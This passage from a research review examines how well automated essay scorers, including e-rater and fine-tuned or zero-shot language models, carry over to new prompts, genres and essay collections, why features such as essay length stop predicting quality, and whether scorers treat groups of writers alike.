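The results by prompt don't show a clear effect of genre. With features alone, the average QWK is 0.73 for the persuasive prompts, 0.62 for the source-dependent ones and 0.59 for the narratives. With PAES, the averages differ little (0.71, 0.67 and 0.68). Prompts 1 and 2 have the same genre and average essay length, but PAES does much better on prompt 1 (0.80 against 0.63). One reason may be that the scale for prompt 1 adds two raters' scores, which cancels some of their disagreement.

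Narratives look much harder in the comparison by Do and colleagues, who average QWK over the overall score and the separate traits. Their best version gets 0.47 and 0.50 on the narrative prompts, 7 and 8, and between 0.59 and 0.67 on the other six. Prompt 7 is also the hardest for nearly every other system they list. PAES averages only 0.36 on it, although its QWK for the overall score alone was 0.72. A scorer can apparently rank stories roughly correctly without scoring their organisation accurately.

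The poor results on prompt 7 could be a real effect of genre. When prompt 7 is held out, the only narratives left in the training data are the 723 essays for prompt 8, about 6% of the total, whereas nearly half of the training essays are source-dependent like the test essays when prompt 3 is held out. But the traits of stories might also be harder to score under any conditions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train the same system on essays from prompt 7 and see whether it still did badly.

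Few studies isolate the effect of genre. In a good test, the same students would write in several genres, and all their texts would be scored on one scale. The test would then compare how much accuracy a scorer loses on a new topic in a familiar genre with how much it loses on a new genre. The Dutch study of 11- and 12-year-olds had nearly this design, but its 67 texts per task are too few to train most scorers.

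### A test with only persuasive essays

Li and Ng built the ICLE++ collection partly to avoid mixing genres. It contains 1,006 persuasive essays on ten prompts by university students learning English. Two annotators graded each essay for overall quality and for ten traits, such as persuasiveness, organisation and vocabulary, and settled disagreements by discussion. Most essays are 500 to 600 words long, so length is a weak indicator of quality.

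Li and Ng tested scorers from 2020 to 2023 that had done well on ASAP. They also fitted a model that never saw the essays and predicted the overall score from the annotators' own trait scores. These are the best QWKs in each condition:

| | ASAP, familiar prompts | ASAP, new prompts | ICLE++, familiar prompts | ICLE++, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer that reads the essay | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
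| Model given human trait scores | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

On ICLE++, the best scorer loses 0.12 on new prompts even though the genre stays the same. But Li and Ng describe the results for familiar and new prompts as similar, and most systems they tried got only 0.28 to 0.34 on familiar prompts. Part of the loss could also come from training on fewer essays, because Li and Ng set aside three prompts for tuning in the test with new prompts.

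Changing the collection lowers accuracy far more than changing the prompt. Even on familiar prompts, the best scorer drops from 0.76 on ASAP to 0.40 on ICLE++. Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the drop, since their scores agreed with a QWK of 0.81. On ASAP, the number of different words in an essay correlates at 0.69 with its score, and longer essays tend to contain more different words. On ICLE++, none of the 86 general features that Li and Ng checked has a correlation with the score above 0.31. ICLE++ also has fewer training essays, which probably lowers accuracy too, but much of the accuracy on ASAP seems to depend on essays varying in length.

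The bottom row of the table shows that the way traits combine into an overall score carries over to new prompts almost without loss. Measuring the traits is harder. The best scorer's QWK on ICLE++ was only 0.20 for persuasiveness, the trait with the largest weight in the overall score.

### Scorers that carried over

Commercial developers had been using general features long before the ASAP competition. In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (2010), Yigal Attali, Brent Bridgeman and Catherine Trapani of ETS tested versions of e-rater that used one set of features and weights for all the prompts of a writing task. They used large samples of essays from the GRE's two writing tasks and from a writing task on TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad. The generic versions agreed with human raters and correlated with other scores almost as well as versions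 fitted to each prompt.

This is strong evidence that a scorer can move to a new prompt without losing much accuracy. But the conditions were favourable, because all prompts of a task ask for the same kind of essay, with the same time limit and rubric, and exam boards write them to be interchangeable. ASAP prompts have much less in common.

A language model can do the same with far fewer graded essays. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on 480 TOEFL essays answering two prompts, one about cooperation and one about choosing what to study. The model then scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays on eight new prompts. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each of these essays, so Gayed converted the model's scores into the same bands.

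The model chose the right band for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.70. It confused low with high only twice, and both essays break off mid-sentence in the public data, so the human raters may have based their scores on text that is now missing. Across the eight prompts, QWK ranged only from 0.68 to 0.73. The model did no better on prompts with topics close to those of the two training prompts.

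The overall stability is impressive, but accuracy varied between prompts. The model correctly classified 79% of the high-band essays on whether people should choose a broad education or specialise. For a prompt about travelling with a tour guide, it correctly classified 63% and put the rest in the medium band. On all prompts it tended to move essays towards the middle, and it classified 42% of the low-band essays as medium.

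Gayed's results alone don't show how much the new prompts reduced accuracy. The best available comparison is with models that Liu, Lu and Qi (2025) fine-tuned on 3,192 essays from the same collection and tested on the same eight prompts. By Gayed's account, these models reached 0.81 on the three bands. The difference of 0.11 is close to the losses on ASAP and ICLE++, but Liu, Lu and Qi used a different model and nearly seven times as many training essays, so the prompts may explain only part of it. Every prompt in both studies calls for an argumentative essay, and Gayed limits his conclusion to that genre.

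### The French certification exam

Wilkens and colleagues trained eight kinds of scorer on 27,683 essays from the *Test de connaissance du français*, a test of French that people take for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. The essays answered 852 prompts, which called for narrative, descriptive or argumentative writing. Each scorer placed essays on the six-level European scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-complete mastery.

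The examiners also prepared a separate set of 961 essays and had between 9 and 55 raters grade each one. Wilkens and colleagues compared four of the scorers with this consensus, and did the same for individual human raters:

| | QWK | Exact level |
|---|---|---|
| Four automated scorers | 0.91–0.92 | 63–67% |
| Two randomly chosen raters per essay | 0.88–0.89 | 59–65% |

The machines agreed with the consensus of many raters as well as or better than individual human raters did. This consensus is a much better standard than usual because it has little random error, and judging people and machines against it in the same way answers Perelman's objection to the 2012 study. The machines' advantage isn't surprising, since training averages out much of the raters' random disagreement.

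But the separate essays come from the same exam as the training essays, with the same kinds of task and the same population of candidates. Wilkens and colleagues did not hold out any genre, and they divided the training data by essay, not by prompt. They showed that one scorer can handle stories, descriptions and arguments, with no consistent bias for or against any task, if it has trained on plenty of each.

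The high QWK is also partly due to the wide range of ability among the candidates. Telling a beginner from a fluent writer is easier than separating two students in the same class, and QWK depends heavily on getting such large differences right. A scorer can therefore have a QWK of 0.91 and still assign the wrong level to more than a third of the essays, as Wilkens and colleagues themselves warn.

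They also looked at essays that the scorers got badly wrong. One candidate wrote "mont sanc" for *mon sac* (my bag) and made many similar mistakes. Human raters placed the essay at B1 for its fluency and syntax, but the machine placed it at A1, two levels lower. The examiners now use an automated scorer alongside human raters, partly because people can detect off-topic answers and the model cannot. The examiners also replace their prompts constantly, which Wilkens and colleagues say could affect the scorer and needs monitoring.

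### Moving to a different collection of essays

A school that buys a scorer usually has different students, tasks and rubrics from those in the training data. In *Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?*, Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed (2026) tested eight scorers designed for new prompts on three collections of essays. They first trained and tested the scorers within each collection, then trained them on some collections and tested them on another. Performance was so inconsistent that they think one collection isn't enough to build a robust scorer. This casts doubt on the many rankings based only on ASAP.

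New methods still have trouble with new prompts. In *MAPLE*, Albatarni, Bashendy and colleagues trained a scorer to learn representations that carry over from one prompt to another. It beat strong competitors by 0.085 in QWK on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, and by 0.03 on LAILA, a collection of 7,859 Arabic essays (Bashendy, Massoud and colleagues, 2025). On ASAP, where score ranges differ from prompt to prompt, it improved scoring on only some traits.

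Part of the inconsistency may come from QWK itself. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) used a mixture of real and artificial data and found cases where QWK was unstable or misleading, depending on the number of essays, the score range and how evenly the scores were spread. All three differ between ASAP prompts, so a QWK of 0.64 on the 723 stories of prompt 8 isn't necessarily comparable to one of 0.66 on prompt 3, which has four possible scores.

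Researchers have begun to vary these conditions separately. In *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, Bexte, Ding and Horbach got better results on new prompts by training on more prompts. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) covers tests in which only the rubric is new.

### Language models with only a rubric

A large language model can grade an essay without any graded examples, so in principle every prompt is equally new to it. Gayed reports that in an early test of this approach, Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023) used GPT-3 to grade the 12,100 TOEFL essays and got a QWK of only 0.39. His fine-tuned Gemma got 0.70 on the same essays and bands. Adding measured features of the text to GPT-3's scores raised its QWK to 0.61.

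Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on three collections, with no training on graded essays. One instruction gave the model only the score scale and, where there were separate traits, their names. The other contained the full rubric. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best on all three collections:

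| Collection | What the model scores | QWK, short instruction | QWK, full rubric | Average error, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score, 1–6 | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| DREsS | Three traits, 1–5 | 0.41 | 0.39 | −0.34 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits, 1–5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.83 |

On ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of source-based persuasive essays, the rubric helped, and the model's average score was almost exactly right. On the other two collections, the same model agreed much less with the human raters and graded more harshly, and the full rubric made both problems worse. The collections differ in their writers and tasks as well as their rubrics, so scoring separate traits isn't the only cause of the drop. But a model that needs no training essays can still be much more accurate on one task than on another.

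Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama with 405 billion parameters was slightly worse than Llama with 70 billion, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, reached only 0.30 on ASAP 2.0. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and GPT-OSS from 2025, so current models may do better. Fine-tuned language models have replaced the older word networks as the natural choice for a new prompt, and Gayed's model needed only 480 graded essays.

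Language models can also score essays more leniently than human raters. Gayed cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did so on TOEFL essays. An exam board therefore can't assume it knows in advance whether a model will score too high or too low.

Kucia and colleagues suggest measuring a model's average error on the new task. People grade a small sample of the essays, and the developer subtracts the average error from all the model's scores. Very few essays were enough to detect the error for grammar and conventions, where the models were consistently too harsh, but content and organisation usually needed far more. The correction can stop a whole class from getting marks that are too low, but it shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't fix the ranking when the model has placed a weak argument above a strong one.

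## Why do features that predict quality in one genre stop predicting it in another?

A scorer measures features that went with good arguments in its training essays, not the arguments themselves, so it can place a weak argument above a strong one. In effect, it learns the average human score for essays with given features, such as 300-word essays with few spelling errors. That average can become wrong for three reasons.

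The texts may change while the standard stays the same. If an exam board keeps its rubric but sets a new topic, good essays will contain different words, which is probably why the word network did so badly on held-out ASAP prompts. Rescaling the features on a batch of ungraded essays can correct for some of these changes.

The standard for good writing may change between genres. A 600-word answer can be excellent as an essay and poor as a memo, because the reader of a memo wants the recommendation in a few lines. Its features are the same in both cases, but the right score differs. Training on ungraded memos can't correct this, however many there are, so somebody has to grade memos or decide what a good memo needs and set the feature weights by hand.

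The conditions of writing may also change what a feature indicates. Most students can't write much in 25 minutes, so a long essay suggests a fluent writer with plenty to say. Almost anyone can write 1,000 words in three days, so length is weaker evidence of fluency when students have that much time. This change is easy to miss because the rubric may be the same and the essays may look similar.

A move from school essays to memos usually involves all three.

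### What e-rater's features take for granted

Attali and Burstein designed the organisation feature of e-rater 2.0 for persuasive and informative essays. A program labels parts of the text as discourse elements, such as a thesis, a main point or a conclusion, and compares them with a five-paragraph plan. The plan has an introduction, three body paragraphs that each pair a main point with a supporting idea, and a conclusion, so a fourth main point adds nothing to the score.

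*Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004) describes an earlier version, in which the score is the number of elements found minus the eight in a full plan (a thesis, three main points, three supporting ideas and a conclusion). Attali and Burstein's 2006 paper includes a labelled student essay about choosing a career, which has a thesis, two main points, one supporting idea and a conclusion. The 2004 formula gives it 5 − 8 = −3. The supporting idea is an anecdote about an unhappy doctor who became a teacher, and it counts only because it directly follows a main point. A personal story might consist entirely of that anecdote, and however well the student told it, it would have no thesis or main points to count.

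The development feature is the average number of words in each element. It suits writing in which a claim needs explanation and examples. It works less well for stories, where a one-line reply can be the turning point, and for memos, which should make each point briefly.

Multiplying the number of elements by their average length gives the number of words in them, so eight elements of 40 words each contain 320 words. Organisation and development together therefore come close to a word count. Perelman notes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that two ETS researchers later found both features so strongly correlated with essay length that they used length instead. In the 2004 analysis, these two features had the largest weights, on average 26% and 14% of the total.

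Two features measure vocabulary, one by average word length and the other by how rare the words are in a large collection of English texts. Both suit formal prose. Perelman objects that e-rater gives more credit for "egregious" than for "bad", although the simpler word suits most modern genres better. Characters in a story also tend to speak in short, common words. Even in the 2004 data, which came from school essays and two admissions tests, the correlation between word length and human scores ranged from 0.08 in grade 9 to 0.38 in grade 12.

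Four more features are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The style checks flag passive sentences, which, as Perelman points out, scientists and engineers often prefer. Length also affects these rates, because the program adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words. A flawless essay of 100 words gets a rate of 1 in 100, while one of 400 words gets 1 in 400. The remaining two features compare an essay's words with those in graded essays on the same prompt, so the program can't compute them for a new prompt until people have graded some essays on it.

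Attali and Burstein's 2006 results suggest that the task may matter. They compared e-rater with human raters on ten sets of essays, and in nine of them e-rater agreed with a human rater at least as well as a second human did. The exception was a set from the GMAT, a business-school admissions test, in which candidates had to criticise the reasoning and evidence in a flawed argument. None of e-rater's features measures whether the criticism is sound.

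### Length and the time allowed

Length is the best-documented example of a proxy that depends on the setting. In the ten sets of essays from 2004, the number of words correlated with the average human score at 0.71 to 0.83, more strongly than any other feature. Perelman gathered results from tests with different time limits and compared how much of the variance in human scores length could explain. He also cites a 1990 study by Norton of untimed essays for a first-year psychology course. The last two columns below follow from his figures:

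| Writing conditions | Variance shared with length | Correlation | Longer text has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 | 72–78% of pairs |
| One hour | About 20% | 0.45 | 65% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less | 60% or less |
| Untimed, limit of 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 | 54% |

The correlation, r, is the square root of the shared variance. The last column shows how often a scorer that always prefers the longer of two texts would be right, compared with half the time for guessing. This rate is calculated as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that lengths and scores jointly follow a normal distribution. The pairwise rate is relevant because reward models learn from pairs of texts and often favour longer answers too.

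If a developer rescales a length-only scorer's output to match the mean and spread of human scores, its QWK is roughly equal to its correlation with those scores. It would therefore get about 0.63 to 0.77 on 25-minute essays, but 0.32 at best on 72-hour essays. For comparison, *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a QWK of 0.67 between two trained raters on a 30-minute TOEFL prompt.

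Those figures assume that the developer adjusts the scorer for each setting. A scorer that keeps its old weights does worse. Suppose length correlated with scores at 0.7 in the training essays, so the best prediction rises by 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. If the correlation in the new essays is r, the average squared error, as a share of the variance in scores, is:

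error = 1 + 0.7² − 2 × 0.7 × r

Giving every essay the average score produces an error of 1. The old scorer does worse than that whenever r is below 0.35, as it is for the 72-hour essays and the psychology essays. Even this calculation favors the old scorer, because it measures each essay's length against others from the same setting. The word counter described earlier gives its top score to any essay of 350 words or more, so it might give every 72-hour essay the same score.

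The figures for short tests are well supported. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, most studies reviewed in *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and quality. It is less certain that the correlation falls when writers have more time. Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, combined data from College Board reports, an unpublished manuscript and his own assessments at MIT, so the prompts, raters and writers all differed. MIT students are presumably more alike in ability than students who take a national test, which would lower the correlation even if time made no difference.

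The psychology essays had a word limit, which makes essays more similar in length and so weakens any correlation with length. If the true correlation were 0.7, as in short tests, a limit that cut the spread of lengths to a quarter would lower it to about 0.24. Such a limit could explain much of the drop to 0.13, but not all of it. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give similar students the same kind of prompt with different time limits.

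### Is length part of good writing?

Researchers at testing companies have long known about the problem. The first e-rater deliberately left out direct measures of length, as Burstein and Chodorow explain in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, but length still influenced its scores. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) found that the 1999 version explained little of the variance in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length alone predicted. The 2001 version did better and depended less on length because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary.

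Length gives a writer room to develop reasons, and it can also be a sign of fluency. Deane (2013), in *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views*, defends fluency as part of writing ability. A writer who struggles for each sentence has less attention left for the argument, so a very short essay in a timed test is evidence of difficulty. Deane favours using machines alongside human raters rather than in place of them.

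Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to find out how much of essay length's influence on scores is legitimate. They used 2,389 essays by students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to discuss whether relating well to students matters more for a teacher than knowing the subject. The researchers combined the students' English grades, reading and listening scores, and confidence in their writing into one measure of proficiency. This measure and background variables explained 38% of the variance in the trained raters' scores, and adding length raised this to 62%.

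The extra 24 percentage points could be bias in favour of long essays. Or length may indicate an ability to develop an argument, which someone can lack even if they read and listen well. The study can't separate these explanations.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers rated essays that the researchers had chosen so that length and the trained raters' scores were unrelated. Among essays the trained raters had given a 2, the trainees gave the short ones 2.33 on average and the long ones 1.49. The trainees may have undervalued length, perhaps because they were used to classroom writing without such tight time limits. Or the trained raters may have overvalued it, in which case the trainees were right that the long essays were worse than the short ones with the same score.

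Deane's defence of length as a scoring feature is convincing for timed essays, but it also explains why length stops predicting quality elsewhere, since fluency limits how much people write only when time is short. Fleckenstein and colleagues add that a five-paragraph essay needs a certain length to develop its argument, whereas readers expect an e-mail to be concise. Deane's defence therefore gives developers no reason to use length when scoring e-mails.

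### The same scorer on two kinds of task

*An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) examined what e-rater measures when the task changes. The study used 192 responses to TOEFL practice tasks by 48 Chinese high-school students. Each student wrote an argumentative essay on a general topic in 30 minutes and a summary of a lecture and a reading passage in 20 minutes, then did both tasks again after nine months of English classes. Human raters judged separate qualities of each text, such as organisation, voice and grammatical accuracy, as well as the quality of argument in the essays and the use of sources in the summaries.

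E-rater's overall score correlated with the number of words at 0.83 to 0.89 on both tasks and both occasions. Its correlations with the human ratings varied much more. The table also shows the correlations after the researchers removed the effect of length, which indicate roughly how e-rater's scores relate to each quality among texts of equal length:

| Human rating | Task | First test | First test, length removed | Second test | Second test, length removed |
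|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of argument | Essay | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Organisation | Essay | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Organisation | Summary | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Voice | Essay | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Voice | Summary | 0.47 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Use of sources | Summary | 0.57 | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

On the second test, e-rater's scores followed organisation more closely in the summaries than in the essays, and voice more closely in the essays. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference for organisation was reversed on the first test. There were 48 students and one prompt for each task, so these details aren't reliable. The students also ranged from near-beginners to advanced learners, which may have strengthened the link with length.

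When the effect of length is removed, the correlation between quality of argument and e-rater's score falls to 0.14 and 0.24, neither of which is statistically significant. The human raters had also tended to give longer essays higher ratings for argument. But when Barkaoui and Woodworth removed the effect of length from those ratings, pairs of raters still agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85. The raters had evidently noticed differences in argument that e-rater's score barely reflected.

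The comparison is somewhat unfair to e-rater, because an overall score also has to reflect other qualities, and removing length also removes what it legitimately contributes to the score. Even so, a scorer that depends so heavily on length has little else to base its scores on in a genre where length relates differently to quality.

### Why a closer fit to human scores doesn't help

In timed essays, length and development mostly go together, so closer agreement with human raters hardly shows whether a scorer judges development or just counts words. Adding more essays of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same overlap.

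Fitting a grader more closely to human scores can even increase its reliance on a proxy. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) compared statistical fitting with a method that sets weights according to ideas about good writing, using essays from a national assessment of American students. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, the statistically fitted versions of e-rater gave length even more weight than human raters did. When the aim is to predict scores, a feature that is easy to measure exactly, such as length, has an advantage over a rough measure of something more important.

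Attali and Burstein (2004) showed that agreement is a poor guide to how a grader weights features. They built versions of e-rater for GMAT essays in which candidates give their own view on an issue, and fixed the share of the total weight that went to length. In the versions without prompt-specific vocabulary, the average kappa (exact agreement corrected for chance) was 0.41 when length had 10% of the weight and 0.42 when it had 50%.

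If a memo were two standard deviations shorter than the average GMAT essay, its length alone would lower the weighted average of its features by 0.2 in the first version and by 1.0 in the second. The GMAT scores give almost no reason to prefer either version, and only human scores for memos could show which penalty is closer to correct.

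## Do automated scorers treat different groups of writers alike?

A change in who is writing is harder to notice than a change of genre, because the prompt, rubric and time limit may all stay the same. It can still make automated scores less accurate, since groups differ in how much they write, which errors they make and what their schools taught them.

The usual accuracy figures can hide unequal treatment of groups. Fitting a scorer by regression makes its errors average out to zero over all the training essays, but not necessarily within each group. If one student in 25 gets half a point too much, the errors balance when the other 24 each get about 0.02 points too little. Correlations can miss the problem too, because adding half a point to every essay from one group doesn't change the correlation within that group.

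### Measuring the gap for a group

Testing companies therefore compare average scores group by group, using the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (machine mean − human mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and dividing by it makes tests with different scales comparable. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, reported these figures for the GRE's issue task, in which test takers discuss a general question:

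| Group | Essays | Human mean | E-rater mean | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |

For mainland China, the difference is 3.41 − 2.96 = 0.45 points. The standard deviation was 0.58 for the human scores and 0.76 for e-rater's, which combine to √((0.58² + 0.76²)/2) = 0.676. The SMD is 0.45/0.676 ≈ 0.67. The published 0.68 presumably comes from unrounded averages. Ramineni and colleagues consider anything up to 0.10 very small, so e-rater passes for every other group in the table.

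The essays from mainland China made up about 4% of the sample, so their gap raised e-rater's overall average by less than 0.02 points, too small to notice without looking at the group separately.

### Why e-rater overrated essays from mainland China

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) had found the same gap in another set of GRE essays. According to a 2014 summary of that study by Bridgeman and colleagues, e-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74 and human raters gave them 3.29, again a difference of 0.45 points. Perelman, quoted in TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*, puts this difference at 0.60 standard deviations. The gap in points is the same in both studies, so their SMDs differ only because their standard deviations do.

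For most other groups, e-rater's average score was nearly the same as the human raters'. In every American gender and ethnic group, e-rater's scores on the issue task correlated more closely with a human rater's scores than two human raters' scores did with each other. But on the argument task, in which test takers analyse somebody else's argument, African American test takers averaged 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater.

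Taiwan shares a language with mainland China but had no such gap on the issue task, so Bridgeman and colleagues suspect the cause is cultural. Coaching schools on the mainland encourage students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatically correct text. Human raters mark down off-topic text, but e-rater can't detect it. The smaller gap on the argument task, where generic passages are harder to fit in, supports this explanation.

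Memorised passages are probably only part of the explanation. Ramineni and colleagues found that issue essays from mainland China were longer than average and scored higher on organisation and vocabulary, but contained more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Five expert raters then rescored 403 essays from three groups, chosen because e-rater and the human raters had disagreed most on them. The review suggested that e-rater is too lenient on language errors, overvalues length and sometimes undervalues content. Because the review covered only the most extreme disagreements, these reasons may not apply to a typical essay.

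Differences between groups' scores may also depend on which errors the software can detect. If speakers of one language often make mistakes that it misses, their essays will look more accurate than they are.

A later report, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), examines whether the fault lay with e-rater, the human raters or both. The raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. Suppose an essay deserves a 5 for length and a 2 for accuracy. A scorer that averages the two gives it 3.5, but a rater who caps essays with serious language errors at 3 would score it lower.

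The two methods agree on essays that deserve similar marks for both qualities, and most essays are presumably like that. They disagree on long essays with many errors, and the essays from mainland China tended to be longer and have more errors than the rest. A weighted sum can therefore fit the whole population well and still be wrong for one group.

Memorised text and leniency on errors would both raise scores, so neither explains why e-rater gave African American test takers lower scores than human raters did. Perhaps their essays were shorter, or stronger in content than in the features e-rater measures, but this is a guess.

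The GRE used e-rater only to check a human rater's score, and a second human scored the essay if the two disagreed. This protected test takers from these gaps, although it wasn't the most accurate option overall. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater® as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, reported that one human score combined with an e-rater score predicted people's results on another occasion slightly better than two human scores did (77.7% within half a point, against 76.6%). But averaging the human and e-rater scores equally would have left half of the 0.45-point gap for test takers in mainland China.

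### Does a scorer built for new prompts treat groups more fairly?

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cross-prompt scorers are fairer than prompt-specific ones. The study used 20,626 argumentative essays that American students in grades 6 to 12 wrote on 12 prompts. Five of the nine scorers were prompt-specific, trained on other essays for the same prompt, and four were cross-prompt, trained only on essays for other prompts.

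They checked for bias by gender, race, disability, economic disadvantage and whether the student was still learning English. Economic disadvantage was the attribute most often linked to bias. They looked for it in three ways: whether economic status predicted the size of a scorer's errors, whether it predicted their direction (too high or too low), and whether it still predicted the direction among students with the same human score. The table shows the average number of prompts, out of 12, with a statistically significant link:

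| Scorers | Average QWK | Size | Direction | Direction, same human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompt-specific | 0.77 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Four of these, without SKIPFLOW-LSTM | 0.78 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Four cross-prompt | 0.61 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Best cross-prompt scorer alone | 0.74 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that prompt-specific scorers are more accurate than cross-prompt ones but often more biased with respect to writers' economic status. Much of the difference in bias comes from one neural network, SKIPFLOW-LSTM, which showed bias on 10 of the 12 prompts by each of the first two measures. Without it, the prompt-specific scorers look fairer than the cross-prompt ones on those two measures and less fair on the third. Even on the third measure, economic status explained less than 3% of the variation in errors.

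The best cross-prompt scorer was a support vector machine, an older statistical method, trained on hand-picked features such as readability and grammar errors. It came fairly close to the best prompt-specific scorer (QWK 0.81) and showed almost no bias by economic status. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend simple models for new prompts.

But the same scorer did worse on other attributes. Among students with the same human score, its errors were linked to gender on four prompts, which was more prompts than for any other scorer, though the links were weak. The direction of its errors was also linked to English-learner status on at least three prompts. So a developer can't check one attribute and assume the scorer is fair on the rest.

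### Language models as graders

Gayed's fine-tuned Gemma, which had kept its accuracy on new TOEFL prompts, looks even-handed at first. The test collection contains 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 languages, and Gayed found that the model chose the right band for 76.5% of the German speakers' essays and 79.1% of the Japanese speakers'. But the errors mostly went in opposite directions:

| Band from human raters | German speakers, correct | Japanese speakers, correct |
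|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| High | 85.6% | 51.6% |

The model often put German speakers' medium essays in a higher band and Japanese speakers' high essays in a lower one. Within each band, it scored speakers of the four European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The mix of languages in the training data doesn't explain this gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of training essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

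This difference may not be bias. The public data include only each essay's band, and the high band covers scores from 4.0 to 5.0. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in that band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' high essays are probably nearer the top of it. If so, a fair scorer would also give them higher scores.

Gayed says his data can't separate the two explanations, but his figures make real differences in quality look likely. The larger a language group's share of high-band essays, the higher the model tended to score its essays relative to their band's average (a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 languages). A bias towards the groups that write best would produce the same pattern, so only the raters' original scores, or new ratings, could show which explanation is right.

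The third measure Yang and colleagues used has a similar problem. If two students from different groups both have a human score of 4, the one from the lower-scoring group is more likely to have had a lenient rater. A perfect scorer would therefore give that student a slightly lower score on average.

ETS has also studied GPT-4o, which graded essays without any scored examples (Johnson and Zhang, 2024, *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*). According to NextShark, GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, while human raters gave 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from human raters, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. If a school added the average error back to every score, as Kucia and colleagues suggest, Asian American students would still average about 0.2 points less than human raters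 gave them.

FutureEd reports that the researchers considered this extra penalty too big to ignore but couldn't explain it. The reason may be that GPT-4o gives too few high scores. If its score rises by only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from human raters, a group of any race with a human average of 4.3 would get 3.2, exactly as reported. Comparing students with the same human score would help test this. The Hechinger Report suggests that telling the model to give more 6s might reduce the gap.

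The Hechinger Report notes that e-rater once inflated TOEFL scores for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Some recent scorers show little bias. On the French certification exam, Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by gender, and no overall bias by language or task. Small biases by language and task appeared only on essays where human raters agreed weakly, and none appeared on the separate set that many raters had graded. These scorers had trained on thousands of essays from the same population of candidates, which probably helped.

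When a group has written few of the training essays, developers can try to add more. In a 2026 ETS study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li had language models write extra essays for under-represented groups. Adding these essays to the training set could reduce bias even when a language model couldn't correctly identify the race they were meant to represent. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training essays rather than from accurately imitating how a group writes.

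### Are human scores the right yardstick?

All these comparisons treat the human score as correct. Suppose raters give one group 0.3 points less than its essays deserve. A scorer that copies the raters will have an SMD of zero and pass, while a scorer that grades every essay correctly will seem to favour the group. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* has the same weakness. It requires a scorer to be accurate enough for every group, about equally accurate across groups, and neither higher nor lower than human raters on average for any group. A scorer could meet all three requirements and still repeat every bias the raters share.

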